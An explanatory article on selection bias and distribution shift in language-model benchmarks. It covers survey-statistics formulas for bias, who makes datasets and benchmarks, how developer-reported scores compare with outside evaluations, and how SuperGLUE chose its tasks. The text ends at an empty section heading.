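# Selection bias in language-model benchmarks and what tests by outside researchers reveal

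## Benchmarks, selection bias and distribution shift

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark might consist of several thousand school mathematics problems and a rule that counts exact answers. In machine learning, the case for a new method depends largely on whether it beats the best earlier score, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). Technology executives now cite benchmark results to shareholders, according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

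Readers of a benchmark score usually care about more than the test items. The target population is the whole range of tasks and texts that the score is meant to represent. For a model that drafts replies to customers, this is every message that customers will send. People choose a small part of that population to include in a benchmark. Selection bias is the error that arises when a task's chance of being included is related to how well models do on it.

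One research community builds the models and also picks most of the tests, so the tests may favour tasks that its models already handle or that a computer can mark cheaply. Outside researchers, who neither build the models nor belong to the community that sets the standard tests, have other tasks in mind, such as sorting interview transcripts into categories or advising a worried patient. Concern about this bias may be exaggerated, however. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, anyone who accepts that progress in AI is real must also accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked.

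### How a benchmark is made

Suppose a team wants to measure how well models judge product reviews. The team chooses the task of classifying each review as favourable or unfavourable, collects 10,000 reviews from a shopping site and pays people to label them. The labellers need written definitions and rules, which social scientists call a codebook, to decide such questions as whether "fine for the price" counts as favourable. The team then divides the reviews at random into a training part, which developers may use as they like, and a test part of perhaps 2,000 reviews. A model's score is the share of test reviews on which its answer matches the label.

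Raji, Bender and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, trace this method to the Common Task Framework of the 1980s, in which competitors worked from the same public training data and submitted their systems to a scoring referee. TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech that first came out on CD-ROM in December 1988, already had separate training and test sets, according to *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2021). Researchers who at first objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour.

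When reviews are split at random into training and test sets, both parts share the same shop, years, slang and labellers' habits. A high test score therefore means that the model will probably do well on more of the same data, but not necessarily on restaurant reviews or on reviews from the same shop five years later. The two parts can be even more alike when the items are sentences, because sentences from one document may end up in both, as *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) points out.

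In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) measured how much random splits inflate scores by comparing them, on seven language tasks, with scores on newly drawn text of a similar kind. On their scale, 1 means no errors and 0 means no better than guessing. A program that labels parts of speech (a tagger), trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles, fell from 0.962 to 0.927 on text from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. A model that detects whether two neighbouring words have changed places fell from 0.808 to 0.450 when the books came from a different collection, though it is debatable whether that counts as "similar" text. The tagger's smaller drop is in some ways more troubling, because the ranking of two versions of the tagger also changed. Removing one component lowered the score on the random split to 0.952 but raised it slightly on the new text, to 0.930.

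A random split can also hide that a model has learned the wrong thing. Elangovan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, studied a model that searches biomedical abstracts for statements that one protein phosphorylates another (attaches a phosphate group to it). Superficial cues, such as the distance between the two protein names, predicted the correct label about equally well in the training and test data, so relying on them would not lower a model's test score. In the test data, 62.5% of the statements the model picked out were real, but when experts checked 30 of its confident findings in new abstracts, only 6 (20%) were real.

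All of these experiments used models that learned one task from one known training set. Current language models learn from much of the web before anybody tests them, so testers no longer know whether a model has already seen the test data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) surveyed 30 models and found that only 9 came with enough published information to judge how far their training data overlapped with the tests. "New" text is also hard to define. *Contextures* (2025) argues that with such a large training set, almost nothing in a test is wholly unfamiliar, and that the change between training and use is in the mix of material. To get text that was certainly new to a model, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on typo-free children's stories and then added typos.

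Developers who know what the popular tests look like can train on similar exercises, which also complicates comparisons, even when no answers have leaked. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task". They do not regard it as cheating, but they argue that it may explain why one family of models appears better than another. One remedy is to give every model the same practice material before comparing them.

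None of this addresses how items are chosen before the split. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 43.3% used new items written by hand, 42.6% reused items from existing benchmarks and 31.2% used items generated by language models, with many benchmarks mixing these sources. Only 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined range of tasks, and 7.0% relied on random draws alone. The paper gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on AIME problems is therefore a poor guide to its arithmetic with large numbers.

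### Selection bias as a formula

Survey statisticians worked out the size of this error long ago, for people who choose whether to answer a questionnaire. The same algebra applies to tasks. Let p(t) be the probability that task t enters the benchmark and a(t) the model's score on it, and let E stand for an average over the target population. The quantity of interest is the target mean, E[a]. Each task counts in the benchmark in proportion to its chance of entry, so the expected benchmark score is about E[p·a] / E[p]. By the definition of covariance, E[p·a] equals E[p]·E[a] + Cov(p, a). Dividing by E[p] and subtracting the target mean leaves

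**expected benchmark score − E[a] ≈ Cov(p, a) / E[p]**

which is the expression that Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, gives for web polls. If the chance of entry has nothing to do with the score, the covariance is zero, and even a peculiar-looking collection of tasks gives the right average.

In a hypothetical target population, 40% of tasks are easy for the model and 60% are hard. If the model scores 90% on the easy tasks and 60% on the hard ones, its true mean score is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 60 = 72%.

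| | Share of target population | Model's score | Chance of entry if makers favour easy tasks | Chance of entry if makers favour hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 40% | 90% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Hard tasks | 60% | 60% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Expected benchmark score | | 72% (true mean) | about 85% | about 62% |

When the makers favour easy tasks, the average chance of entry is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38 and the covariance is 5.04 percentage points, so the bias is 5.04 / 0.38, or about 13 points. Easy tasks are 40% of the target population but 84% of the benchmark. When the makers favour hard tasks, the covariance becomes −5.04, the average chance of entry rises to 0.52, and the benchmark score is almost 10 points too low. Some real benchmarks do favour hard tasks. SuperGLUE, a suite of language tests from 2019, sought tasks that were difficult for the models of the day, and some open calls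 for questions accept only those that leading models fail. Selection by a community of model builders can therefore make models look worse than they are.

The same formula gives the error in the difference between two models' scores, which is Cov(p, a_A − a_B) / E[p] for models A and B. If the makers favour tasks that suit both models equally, both scores are inflated but the difference between them is correct. This may partly explain why, in image recognition, rankings carried over well from one dataset to another but scores did not. The Max Planck essay describes this pattern and adds that rankings are less stable on today's benchmarks that combine many language tasks.

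A bigger benchmark does not help. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrote the error as a product of three terms:

**error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ**

Here ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and having a high value, f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the spread of the values. Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election, where the correlation for Trump voters was about −0.005. Even a correlation that small would make the stated preferences of 2.3 million voters only about as accurate as a random sample of 400. If a benchmark had 1,000 items taken from a million possible tasks, and the model could do 72% of the million, a correlation of 0.01 would raise its score to about 86%. The usual margin of error for 1,000 items would be only about two points either way.

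Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, introduced selection bias on purpose. They used a collection of conversations in which users had rated every answer from a language model, so the true average was known. They then made rejected answers about twice as likely to be sampled as the others. The resulting estimate was moderately off and stayed off as the sample grew. The 95% confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong value and contained the true average far less than 95% of the time.

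If a benchmark's makers know each task's chance of entry, p(t), they can correct the selection bias by weighting each item by 1 / p(t). In the table's easy-leaning benchmark, each hard item would count eight times as much as an easy one, and the weighted score would return to 72%. For most benchmarks nobody knows these chances, and some tasks have no chance of entry, which weighting cannot correct. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks score at least some answers by exact match, which leaves little room for tasks without a single correct wording. Bethlehem's formula for people whom a survey cannot reach also applies to such tasks. The bias equals the share of tasks that is missing times the difference between the average scores on included and missing tasks. If a fifth of the target tasks can never enter, and the model scores 20 points lower on them, the benchmark score is 4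 points too high even when the makers sample the rest perfectly.

Benchmark makers can check whether the tasks they chose differ from the pool they chose from. *RealSWE* (2026), a test of programs that write software, keeps 381 of 1,229 tasks from two existing benchmarks. It compares these with the 848 tasks left out and finds the chosen tasks no easier, no smaller and no more concentrated in a few software projects. More benchmark makers could run this useful check, but it cannot detect bias in how the pool itself was selected.

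### Problems that look like selection bias

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It raises a(t) on the leaked items, regardless of p(t). Randomly selected items can still leak, and a skewed selection can make a model's score misleading even if the model never saw any of the items.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or concept it is named after. In Bean and colleagues' description of GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, the concept is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the measure is an exact match with the correct answer. If a model could get the answers from surface cues, its score would be weak evidence of its reasoning, even on a random sample of all the word problems ever written. Raji and colleagues complain more broadly that suites sold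 as tests of "general" ability are collections of whatever tasks were at hand. Their complaint concerns both construct validity and selection, and problems with the two often occur together in practice.

The phrase "selection bias" also has an unrelated meaning in this literature. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a model's tendency to prefer certain answer positions or labels in multiple-choice questions. For example, a model that chose option A may choose A again after the text of options A and B is swapped. This meaning concerns how the model chooses answers, rather than how questions are chosen for the test.

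### When the data change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or tune a model and the data the model is later tested or used on. Selection bias, by contrast, concerns which tasks are in the test. If X is the text and Y is the correct label, three things can change in a distribution shift.

The distribution of inputs, P(X), can change. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of programs trained on experts' film reviews, which do poorly on the long reviews that ordinary filmgoers write, though "favourable" means the same in both.

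The frequency of the labels, P(Y), can change. A filter might catch 90% of abusive posts and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half abusive, about 95% of its flags are correct. On a forum where 2% of posts are abusive, about 27% are correct, although the filter's error rates are the same. A shift like this may explain part of the phosphorylation model's failure, if statements about phosphorylation are rarer in a random draw of abstracts than in the labelled collection.

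Finally, the correct label for the same text can change, which changes P(Y | X). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that a negative word can become slang for something good. A model that learned "sick" as a complaint will then misread praise. The correct label can also change suddenly when a new project's codebook sets different boundaries between categories.

A domain is a kind of text or task with its own source, style, period and purpose, such as news reports or product reviews. Out-of-domain evaluation tests a model on a domain that did not guide its development. The aim is to learn how far a result holds beyond the data on which it was obtained, which is called external validity. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* (Liao, Taori and Schmidt, 2022) distinguishes a task, such as reading comprehension, from the particular dataset and measure used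 to represent it. A claim about the task needs evidence from more than one such combination of dataset and measure.

It is unclear how many outside datasets are enough. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested models repeatedly on several unfamiliar datasets during additional training. After allowing for performance on familiar data, they found that better results on one unfamiliar dataset went with better results on another in some cases and worse results in others, depending on the model. A single result on outside data, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence about the next outside dataset. Elangovan and colleagues add that "out of distribution" is too convenient an excuse for failure, since almost any text qualifies unless someone first defines the target population.

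### Four questions about independence

A test may be "outside" in only one respect, so it helps to ask who chose the task, who made the data, who ran the test and who paid for it.

The choice of task largely determines p(t), so selection bias comes mainly from that choice. A hospital that picks questions it needs answered has a different p(t) from a laboratory that picks questions that are easy to mark.

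Whoever makes the data chooses the domain, the codebook and the labels, and being independent does not guarantee that they choose well. The 29 experts who classified benchmarks for Bean and colleagues all worked from one codebook, but when two of them read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Testing a model involves elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and settings to get its best performance. Elangovan and colleagues cite experiments in which prompt changes that should not have mattered moved accuracy by more than 25 points, in models as old as GPT-4. Developers know how to get the most out of their own model and may report a score that no ordinary user would reach. An outside tester can underestimate a model by blaming it for a low score caused by a clumsy prompt.

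Money can influence all of these decisions, including whether anyone publishes the result. DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored the early speech and translation contests that Raji and colleagues describe. IBM supplied data, and the competitors handed their systems to a referee for independent scoring. But Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, who worked in the field or funded it, strongly influenced the choice of problem.

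## Who makes the datasets

Researchers have published thousands of datasets since the early DARPA contests, and anyone can now add another. But most machine-learning experiments have relied on datasets from a small number of institutions.

### Counting uses

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) counted how often papers used datasets from each institution. Their data came from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of papers, datasets and results that Facebook researchers created and anyone could add to. They credited each use of a dataset to the institution of the last-named author on the paper that introduced it. Twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses. In a looser count of 78,289 uses, nine institutions accounted for more than half: Princeton, Stanford, Microsoft, AT&T, Max Planck, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Google, New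 York University and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Both counts cover all of machine learning, including image recognition. Princeton probably ranks first because of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled images that a Princeton group introduced in 2009.

To measure concentration, Koch and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If there are n datasets, xᵢ is the number of times papers use dataset i, and x̄ is the average number of uses, then

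**G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)**

The Gini coefficient is the average gap in use between two datasets, divided by twice the average use. Koch and colleagues multiply it by n / (n − 1), where n is the number of datasets, to correct for small samples. If a field has three datasets, one used eight times and the others once each, the corrected Gini is 0.70. If one dataset had all ten uses, it would be 1, and an even split would give 0. By 2020 the median Gini for a research task, such as face recognition, was 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimate that the Gini rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. Across institutions, it rose above 0.80.

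Language processing was different. Koch and colleagues separately analyzed 33,034 dataset uses to see whether researchers working on a task used datasets made for that task or borrowed them from another.

| Median across task communities | All tasks | Computer vision | Language processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often papers borrow datasets from other tasks | 57.8% | 71.9% | 27.4% |
| Share of datasets made for the task | 62.5% | 53.3% | 76.0% |

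Half of the language-processing communities borrowed datasets from other tasks less than 27.4% of the time, and in more than half of them, at least 76% of the datasets were made for the task. The median borrowing rate rises to 40% if smaller tasks are included. Concentration also grew more slowly in language processing than elsewhere, and whether it grew there at all is unclear in some versions of the statistical model. One possible reason is that text is easier to collect and label than images.

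A low rate of borrowing datasets from other tasks does not show that language benchmarks suit the people who will use the models. A "task" in Papers With Code is a category that machine-learning researchers use to sort their own work. If one language-processing group builds a dataset of film reviews and another uses it to test sentiment classifiers, the dataset counts as made for the task. A political scientist may need to sort parliamentary speeches, a task that may not be in the catalogue at all. The borrowing rate measures how often datasets move between tasks, not between professions, so it could be zero in a field that wrote all its own tests.

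Among the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 230 had only academic authors, 186 had authors from both universities and industry, and 33 had only industry authors. Universities therefore help make most benchmarks. But these papers appeared at the field's own leading conferences, and many of the academics presumably build models too.

*Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) examines 30 widely used tests of question answering and reading. Thirteen had a co-author from the Allen Institute for AI and eight had one from the University of Washington, both in Seattle. All but one of the tests were in English only. The makers most often built a new test because they wanted one that was harder, more novel or more realistic. People wrote or labelled material for 29 of the tests, but the papers for 17 of these gave no demographic information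 about those people.

Kraft and colleagues also found that the content leans towards North America and Western Europe. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, 56% of the places they could identify were in the United States. They could not test whether the makers' backgrounds caused the lean. BoolQ's questions came from Google searches, so the people searching may have influenced it as much as the people who built the test.

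### More model makers, the same few benchmark makers?

Far more organisations build language models now than a few years ago. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, count at most two new model makers in any year before 2021, and 95 in 2023. They asked whether influence over benchmarks had spread in the same way. They used a Stanford catalogue of 418 model releases and a registry of 248 benchmarks kept by the company Evidently AI. Of those benchmarks, 134 met their requirements for open data and code.

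Each benchmark gets a score for its influence:

**a = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars)**

The stars are bookmarks that programmers give to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The benchmark's score is divided equally among its authors' institutions, and an institution's "authority" is the sum of its shares. With natural logarithms, a benchmark with 1,000 citations and 1,000 stars scores about 8.6, so four institutions would receive about 2.2 each. Ten times as many citations would add only 2.3 to the benchmark's score. An institution therefore gains authority mostly by contributing to many benchmarks rather than producing one very famous one.

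By this measure, the leading institution held 31% of all authority, and the top three of 424 institutions held almost half. Cebrian and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of 0.89. Three countries (the United States, China and the United Kingdom) produced 83% of the benchmarks.

These figures are less reliable than they look. Cebrian and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to name each author's main institution and country in the year of publication, rather than taking affiliations from the papers. If the model lacks information about where a junior researcher worked, it may name a famous institution, which would exaggerate the concentration. Variant spellings of one institution's name would make it look smaller. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that such errors could meaningfully change the results.

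Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It gives a Gini coefficient of 0.89 for both institutions and countries, but its robustness checks start from a baseline of 0.675. It also reports the sum of the institutions' squared shares as 0.042, although a single share of 31% would alone contribute 0.096.

The contrast with model makers is shaky too. The most prolific maker accounts for about 17% of models, compared with 31% of benchmark authority for the leading institution. But the first figure is a simple count, in which an obscure model counts as much as GPT-4, while the second depends on citations. There is no contrast by country, because the same three countries account for about 87% of the models whose makers' location is known. Koch and colleagues' count makes it likely that a few institutions have outsized influence over benchmarks, but it is much less certain that this influence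 is more concentrated than model-making.

### How a broad benchmark chose its tasks

A small group of makers could still produce a representative benchmark if they searched widely for tasks. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues tried this with HELM, a Stanford benchmark covering 30 models, which they described in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). Earlier suites had mostly gathered existing datasets, but the HELM team first listed what a language model might be asked to do and then chose from the list, so readers could see what was left out.

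The list came from the research tracks of ACL 2022, a major language-processing conference. For each of the 22 tracks, the team wrote down the standard tasks that researchers in that area study, such as part-of-speech tagging and grammatical error correction for the syntax track. The entry for computational social science and cultural analytics is "No canonical tasks/not task-centric". Four other tracks, including the one for practical applications, also had no standard tasks.

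The team then removed tasks unsuitable for models of English text, such as translation and image captioning, and kept those it judged to be "user-facing". That left question answering, information retrieval, summarisation, sentiment analysis and toxicity detection. A sixth category, miscellaneous text classification, partly covered the rest.

This procedure would exclude social scientists' work even if nobody preferred easy tasks. Social scientists had many labelled datasets, some of which were later collected in the benchmark BenCSSmark, but no single task that a whole conference track recognised as standard. In the selection formula, p(t) was close to zero for most of their tasks before anyone considered how well models did on them. This exclusion made HELM's scores too high if models do worse on the excluded tasks. That is plausible, since developers have more reason to work on standard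 tasks, but HELM's own results cannot show whether it is true.

Liang and colleagues called the selection of standard tasks subjective and said that the field's traditional tasks are not necessarily the ones that matter most to society or the economy.

### The case for a few shared tests

HELM also shows why researchers want common tests. Before it, the average model had results on 17.9% of HELM's 16 core scenarios (combinations of a task and a type of text). The papers that introduced Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no datasets in common, so readers could not use them to compare the two models. HELM raised the average coverage to 96% and gave every model the same style of prompt. This took 4,939 runs, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones.

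Creating the data also costs money. Koch and colleagues point out that when a rich institution pays to collect and label data, poorer groups can use it for free. Some data, such as medical records or the logs of self-driving cars, is available to only a few organisations. And when many researchers work on the same dataset, they are more likely to find its flaws.

The main problem with concentration is that it reinforces itself. A researcher gains credibility by doing well on a famous dataset, even if a less famous one fits the problem better, so the famous dataset attracts still more users. Its makers and funders then influence what the field works on. Of the eight leading face-recognition datasets that Koch and colleagues examined, four had been funded entirely by companies, the US military or the Chinese government.

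Branford and Kraft (2026) write in *The Benchmark Trap* that the prestige and trust that come with a top score go increasingly to well-funded laboratories, because few others can afford to build competitive models. They discuss FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems that the research organisation Epoch AI hired mathematicians to write. OpenAI paid for it, and neither organisation disclosed this until OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a FrontierMath score, in December 2024. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. The arrangement was a serious conflict of interest, though it does not show that the score was wrong.

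Cebrian and colleagues simulated a field in which each newcomer either publishes a new benchmark or picks an existing one, favouring those that are popular and not yet overused. A small but steady supply of new benchmarks was enough to stop use from concentrating on a few, while a stronger dislike of overused ones made little difference. The simulation does not track who makes the benchmarks, so one company could supply all the new ones. Koch and colleagues found that researchers were already creating plenty of new datasets but using them less than the established ones. They recommend funding people at poorer institutions to make good datasets and rewarding dataset work in general.

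### Who runs the tests and reports the scores

Developers also choose which results to publish. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reports that press releases and company blog posts have replaced peer-reviewed papers as the main place to establish what a model can do, and that companies highlight selected benchmarks there. A developer could publish only accurate scores and still make its model look better than it is by leaving out the tests on which it did badly.

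In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Only 8 included any third-party evaluation. Only 8 compared the new model with rivals rerun under the same conditions, and 22 used at least some rival scores copied from elsewhere. Language models coded the reports, but two worked independently, a third settled their disagreements, and a program checked that every quotation they relied on appeared in the report.

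*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger count, covering about 102,000 published results. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, and that party was usually not the developer. Reporting by developers alone was most common for agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a task in many steps, at 15.1%. For safety benchmarks it was 0.8%. The more general problem is that hardly anyone checks anyone else's scores. Of 181 groups of scores where several organisations had used the same measure, 94 showed a disagreement above the 5% threshold, although the threshold makes no allowance for chance.

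Direct comparisons suggest that developers' scores are close to what outsiders get, and perhaps slightly high. Epoch AI compared published scores with its own for one model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. None of the differences was statistically significant. OpenAI, for example, reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. Developers had published the scores for seven of the models, and six of those scores were higher than Epoch AI's, by at most 2.8 points. The comparison could easily miss a small bias, because a gap had to reach roughly 4 to 6 points to be significant.

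SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) estimates the developers' average advantage at 5.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5 to 6.6, across 194 pairs of scores. This estimate deserves less weight because language models did much of the matching between sources and only 15 benchmarks had enough data. The project's methods page, *How We Built This*, also describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, far below 5.0.

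Developers and outside testers can report different scores without anyone having cheated. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got an average of about 55% over 16 runs and attributed the difference to test settings. Such explanations are hard to check. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider had reported a score, the developers' entries in the *Evaluation Cards* data contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them.

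Selection bias is sometimes deliberate. Branford and Kraft cite an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Epoch AI's comparison included a Llama 4 model and found no significant difference, so agreement on one benchmark provides limited reassurance about the others.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared evaluations of models' effects on society, such as bias, privacy and pollution, in 186 release reports from developers and 248 later sources, most of them entirely by third parties. The researchers rated the detail of each evaluation from 0 (none reported) to 3. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Part of this gap arises because the researchers searched for third-party work on each topic, so those sources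 nearly always reported something, while a developer's release report scored 0 for every topic it left out.

Third parties also depend on developers for some facts, including how much computing power went into training, and how many people labelled the data and in which countries. One person at a company told the interviewers that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect the business directly or are required by regulation. Third parties are selective too. They mostly test well-known American models, followed by Chinese ones, so the developer's own scores may be the only ones available for a little-known model.

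## SuperGLUE and the choice of tasks

SuperGLUE is a suite of eight English-language tasks released in 2019, three years before HELM. Its makers published their rules for choosing tasks and named some they rejected, so readers can follow the selection and estimate its effect on the scores.

### From GLUE to SuperGLUE

SuperGLUE replaced GLUE (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), an easier suite that combined nine existing datasets. In one GLUE task, a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in another, whether a sentence from a film review is favourable. In the other seven, the model receives two pieces of text and must decide, for example, whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, or whether one sentence follows from another. The GLUE score is the average of the model's scores on the nine tasks.

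Wang and colleagues built SuperGLUE from existing datasets that they regarded as "implicitly agreed upon by the NLP [natural language processing] community as challenging and interesting."

GLUE soon became too easy. BERT, a Google model from 2018, scored 80.2. By July 2019 the best system had reached 88.4, above the 87.1 estimated for non-experts. All six researchers who created GLUE then worked on its successor. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) kept GLUE's two hardest tasks, which were RTE and a version of the Winograd pronoun test (WSC), and added six new ones.

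| Task | What the model must do | BERT | People | Validation items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 77.4 | 89.0 | 3,270 |
| CB | Decide whether a statement follows from a short text | 79.7 | 97.4 | 57 |
| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect of an event | 70.6 | 100.0 | 100 |
| MultiRC | Mark each suggested answer to a question true or false | 47.0 | 66.9 | 953 |
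| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name using a news article | 71.7 | 91.5 | about 10,000 |
| RTE | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 71.6 | 93.6 | 278 |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts | 69.5 | 80.0 | 638 |
| WSC | Decide whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 64.3 | 100.0 | 104 |
| Average | | 69.0 | 89.8 | |

SuperGLUE gives every task equal weight in the overall score because its makers had no fair way to choose other weights. The test set for CB has 250 items and the one for ReCoRD has about 10,000, so one CB item counts as much as about 40 ReCoRD items.

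### How the makers picked the tasks

SuperGLUE's makers publicly asked language-processing researchers for tasks and received about 30 proposals. They checked these against a list of rules, then tested BERT and paid online workers on the remaining tasks. The six new tasks they chose are about a fifth of the proposals.

| Rule | Likely effect on models' scores |
|---|---|
| A language-processing researcher must propose the task | Higher, if researchers propose tasks they already work on |
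| The task needs no specialist knowledge, which rules out medical notes and scientific papers | Higher, if models do worse on specialist text |
| A program can mark the answers reliably | Probably higher, since this rules out much free writing |
| Public training data already exists | Higher, because developers can practise |
| Inputs and outputs are simple | Higher, because a general model needs no redesign |
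| The licence allows research use | Unclear |
| Most people can do the task with little training | Higher, if models also struggle with what people find hard |
| BERT does clearly worse than people | Lower |

Most of these effects are guesses, because nobody tested models on everything the rules excluded. The ban on specialist knowledge supports Raji and colleagues' complaint about "general" tests, since a hospital would learn little from SuperGLUE about how a model handles clinical notes.

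The makers also filtered individual items in CB, keeping only those on which the labellers agreed more than 80% of the time. This removed ambiguous cases and probably raised both model and human scores.

Accounts differ on how many proposed tasks were rejected under the BERT rule. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, write that SuperGLUE's makers had to exclude the large majority because BERT already matched or beat the paid workers. Bowman was one of the makers, but the original paper lists licences and complicated formats as reasons for rejection, as well as tasks being too easy for BERT. The makers turned down many medical datasets because users needed the owners' permission, and they rejected QuAC, a set of question-and-answer conversations, because its format might push researchers into building special-purpose models.

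The paper gives scores for both BERT and people on six of the rejected tasks. On those six, BERT averages 72.9 and people 72.4. By a rough calculation, adding them to the eight accepted tasks would have cut people's lead over BERT from 20.8 points to about 12, but raised BERT's average by less than two points, from 69.0 to 70.7. The rule removed tasks with a small gap between BERT and people, and on some of these both did badly. For instance, BERT scored 67.2 and people 66.7 at spotting insincere questions on Quora.

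The calculation mixes different scoring measures and covers only tasks whose creators agreed to be named. Still, it suggests that the selection greatly exaggerated how far BERT was behind people but lowered BERT's own score only slightly. Some of the human scores were also doubtful, since Wang and colleagues call them conservative and say they depended on how clear the instructions were and how hard the workers tried.

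The BERT rule could keep scores low only while new models shared BERT's weaknesses. Bowman and Dahl object that a model can do well on tests built from another model's failures just by making different mistakes. They also say that all eight tasks were effectively saturated by 2021.

### Would other tasks have produced another winner?

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) examines how much the choice of tasks affects the ranking of models. The team, from Google and DeepMind, started with more than 55 models that already had a score on each SuperGLUE task. For each combination of tasks, they averaged each model's scores and ranked the models again.

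Across the 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks, six models came first at least once, and models filled the top three places in almost 60 different ways. Rankings on single tasks agreed only moderately with the full ranking. The average Kendall correlation was 0.648, so roughly 82% of pairs of models came in the same order in both.

In a smaller comparison of well-known designs, the Universal Transformer came first on the pronoun task. A "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its parts for each word, came first on the word-meaning task. The Switch Transformer, a related design, came first on all eight tasks combined.

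Dehghani and colleagues call this dependence on the choice of tasks "task selection bias", a looser term than selection bias in the survey formula. The re-ranking shows that choosing other tasks would have produced different winners, but not that SuperGLUE's makers favoured tasks that suited a particular kind of model.

Three of the model designs in the smaller comparison did not reach the top five in any of the task combinations shown. Dehghani and colleagues conclude that benchmark suites are quite good at screening out designs that do badly on most tasks.

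### Reviewers and the standard tests

*The Benchmark Lottery* uses "community bias" to mean the wider research community's influence on which tasks are considered important. Researchers can test a new method on any dataset they like, but they need reviewers to accept their papers. Reviewers often complain that a paper leaves out a standard dataset or does not beat the best score on it, so researchers learn to choose the benchmarks that reviewers expect.

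To support this, Dehghani and colleagues checked papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and found that all of them had used GLUE. Pressure from reviewers would explain this, but so would a shared belief that GLUE was useful. The papers may also have earned their citations partly by doing well on GLUE.

They add that seven of GLUE's eight tasks (there are actually nine) involve comparing pieces of text. This could favour the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, because it can read two texts together and relate each word in one to each word in the other. That advantage is not always usable in practice. For example, a search engine with a million documents cannot run a large model on every pair of query and document, so it may need a model that condenses each document separately in advance. They suggest that with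 other tasks, researchers might have put more effort into convolutional networks, which process text through small sliding windows.

The models in the re-ranking provide a limited test of this idea. Their scores come from *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021), which included two convolutional designs. These scored 58.3 and 63.1 on SuperGLUE, against 71.7 for the standard Transformer. They were also worse at summarising news articles and translating English into German, neither of which involves comparing two texts, so the comparison tasks cannot fully explain why these two designs did worse. Other convolutional designs might have done better.

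### How much of the reshuffling is noise?

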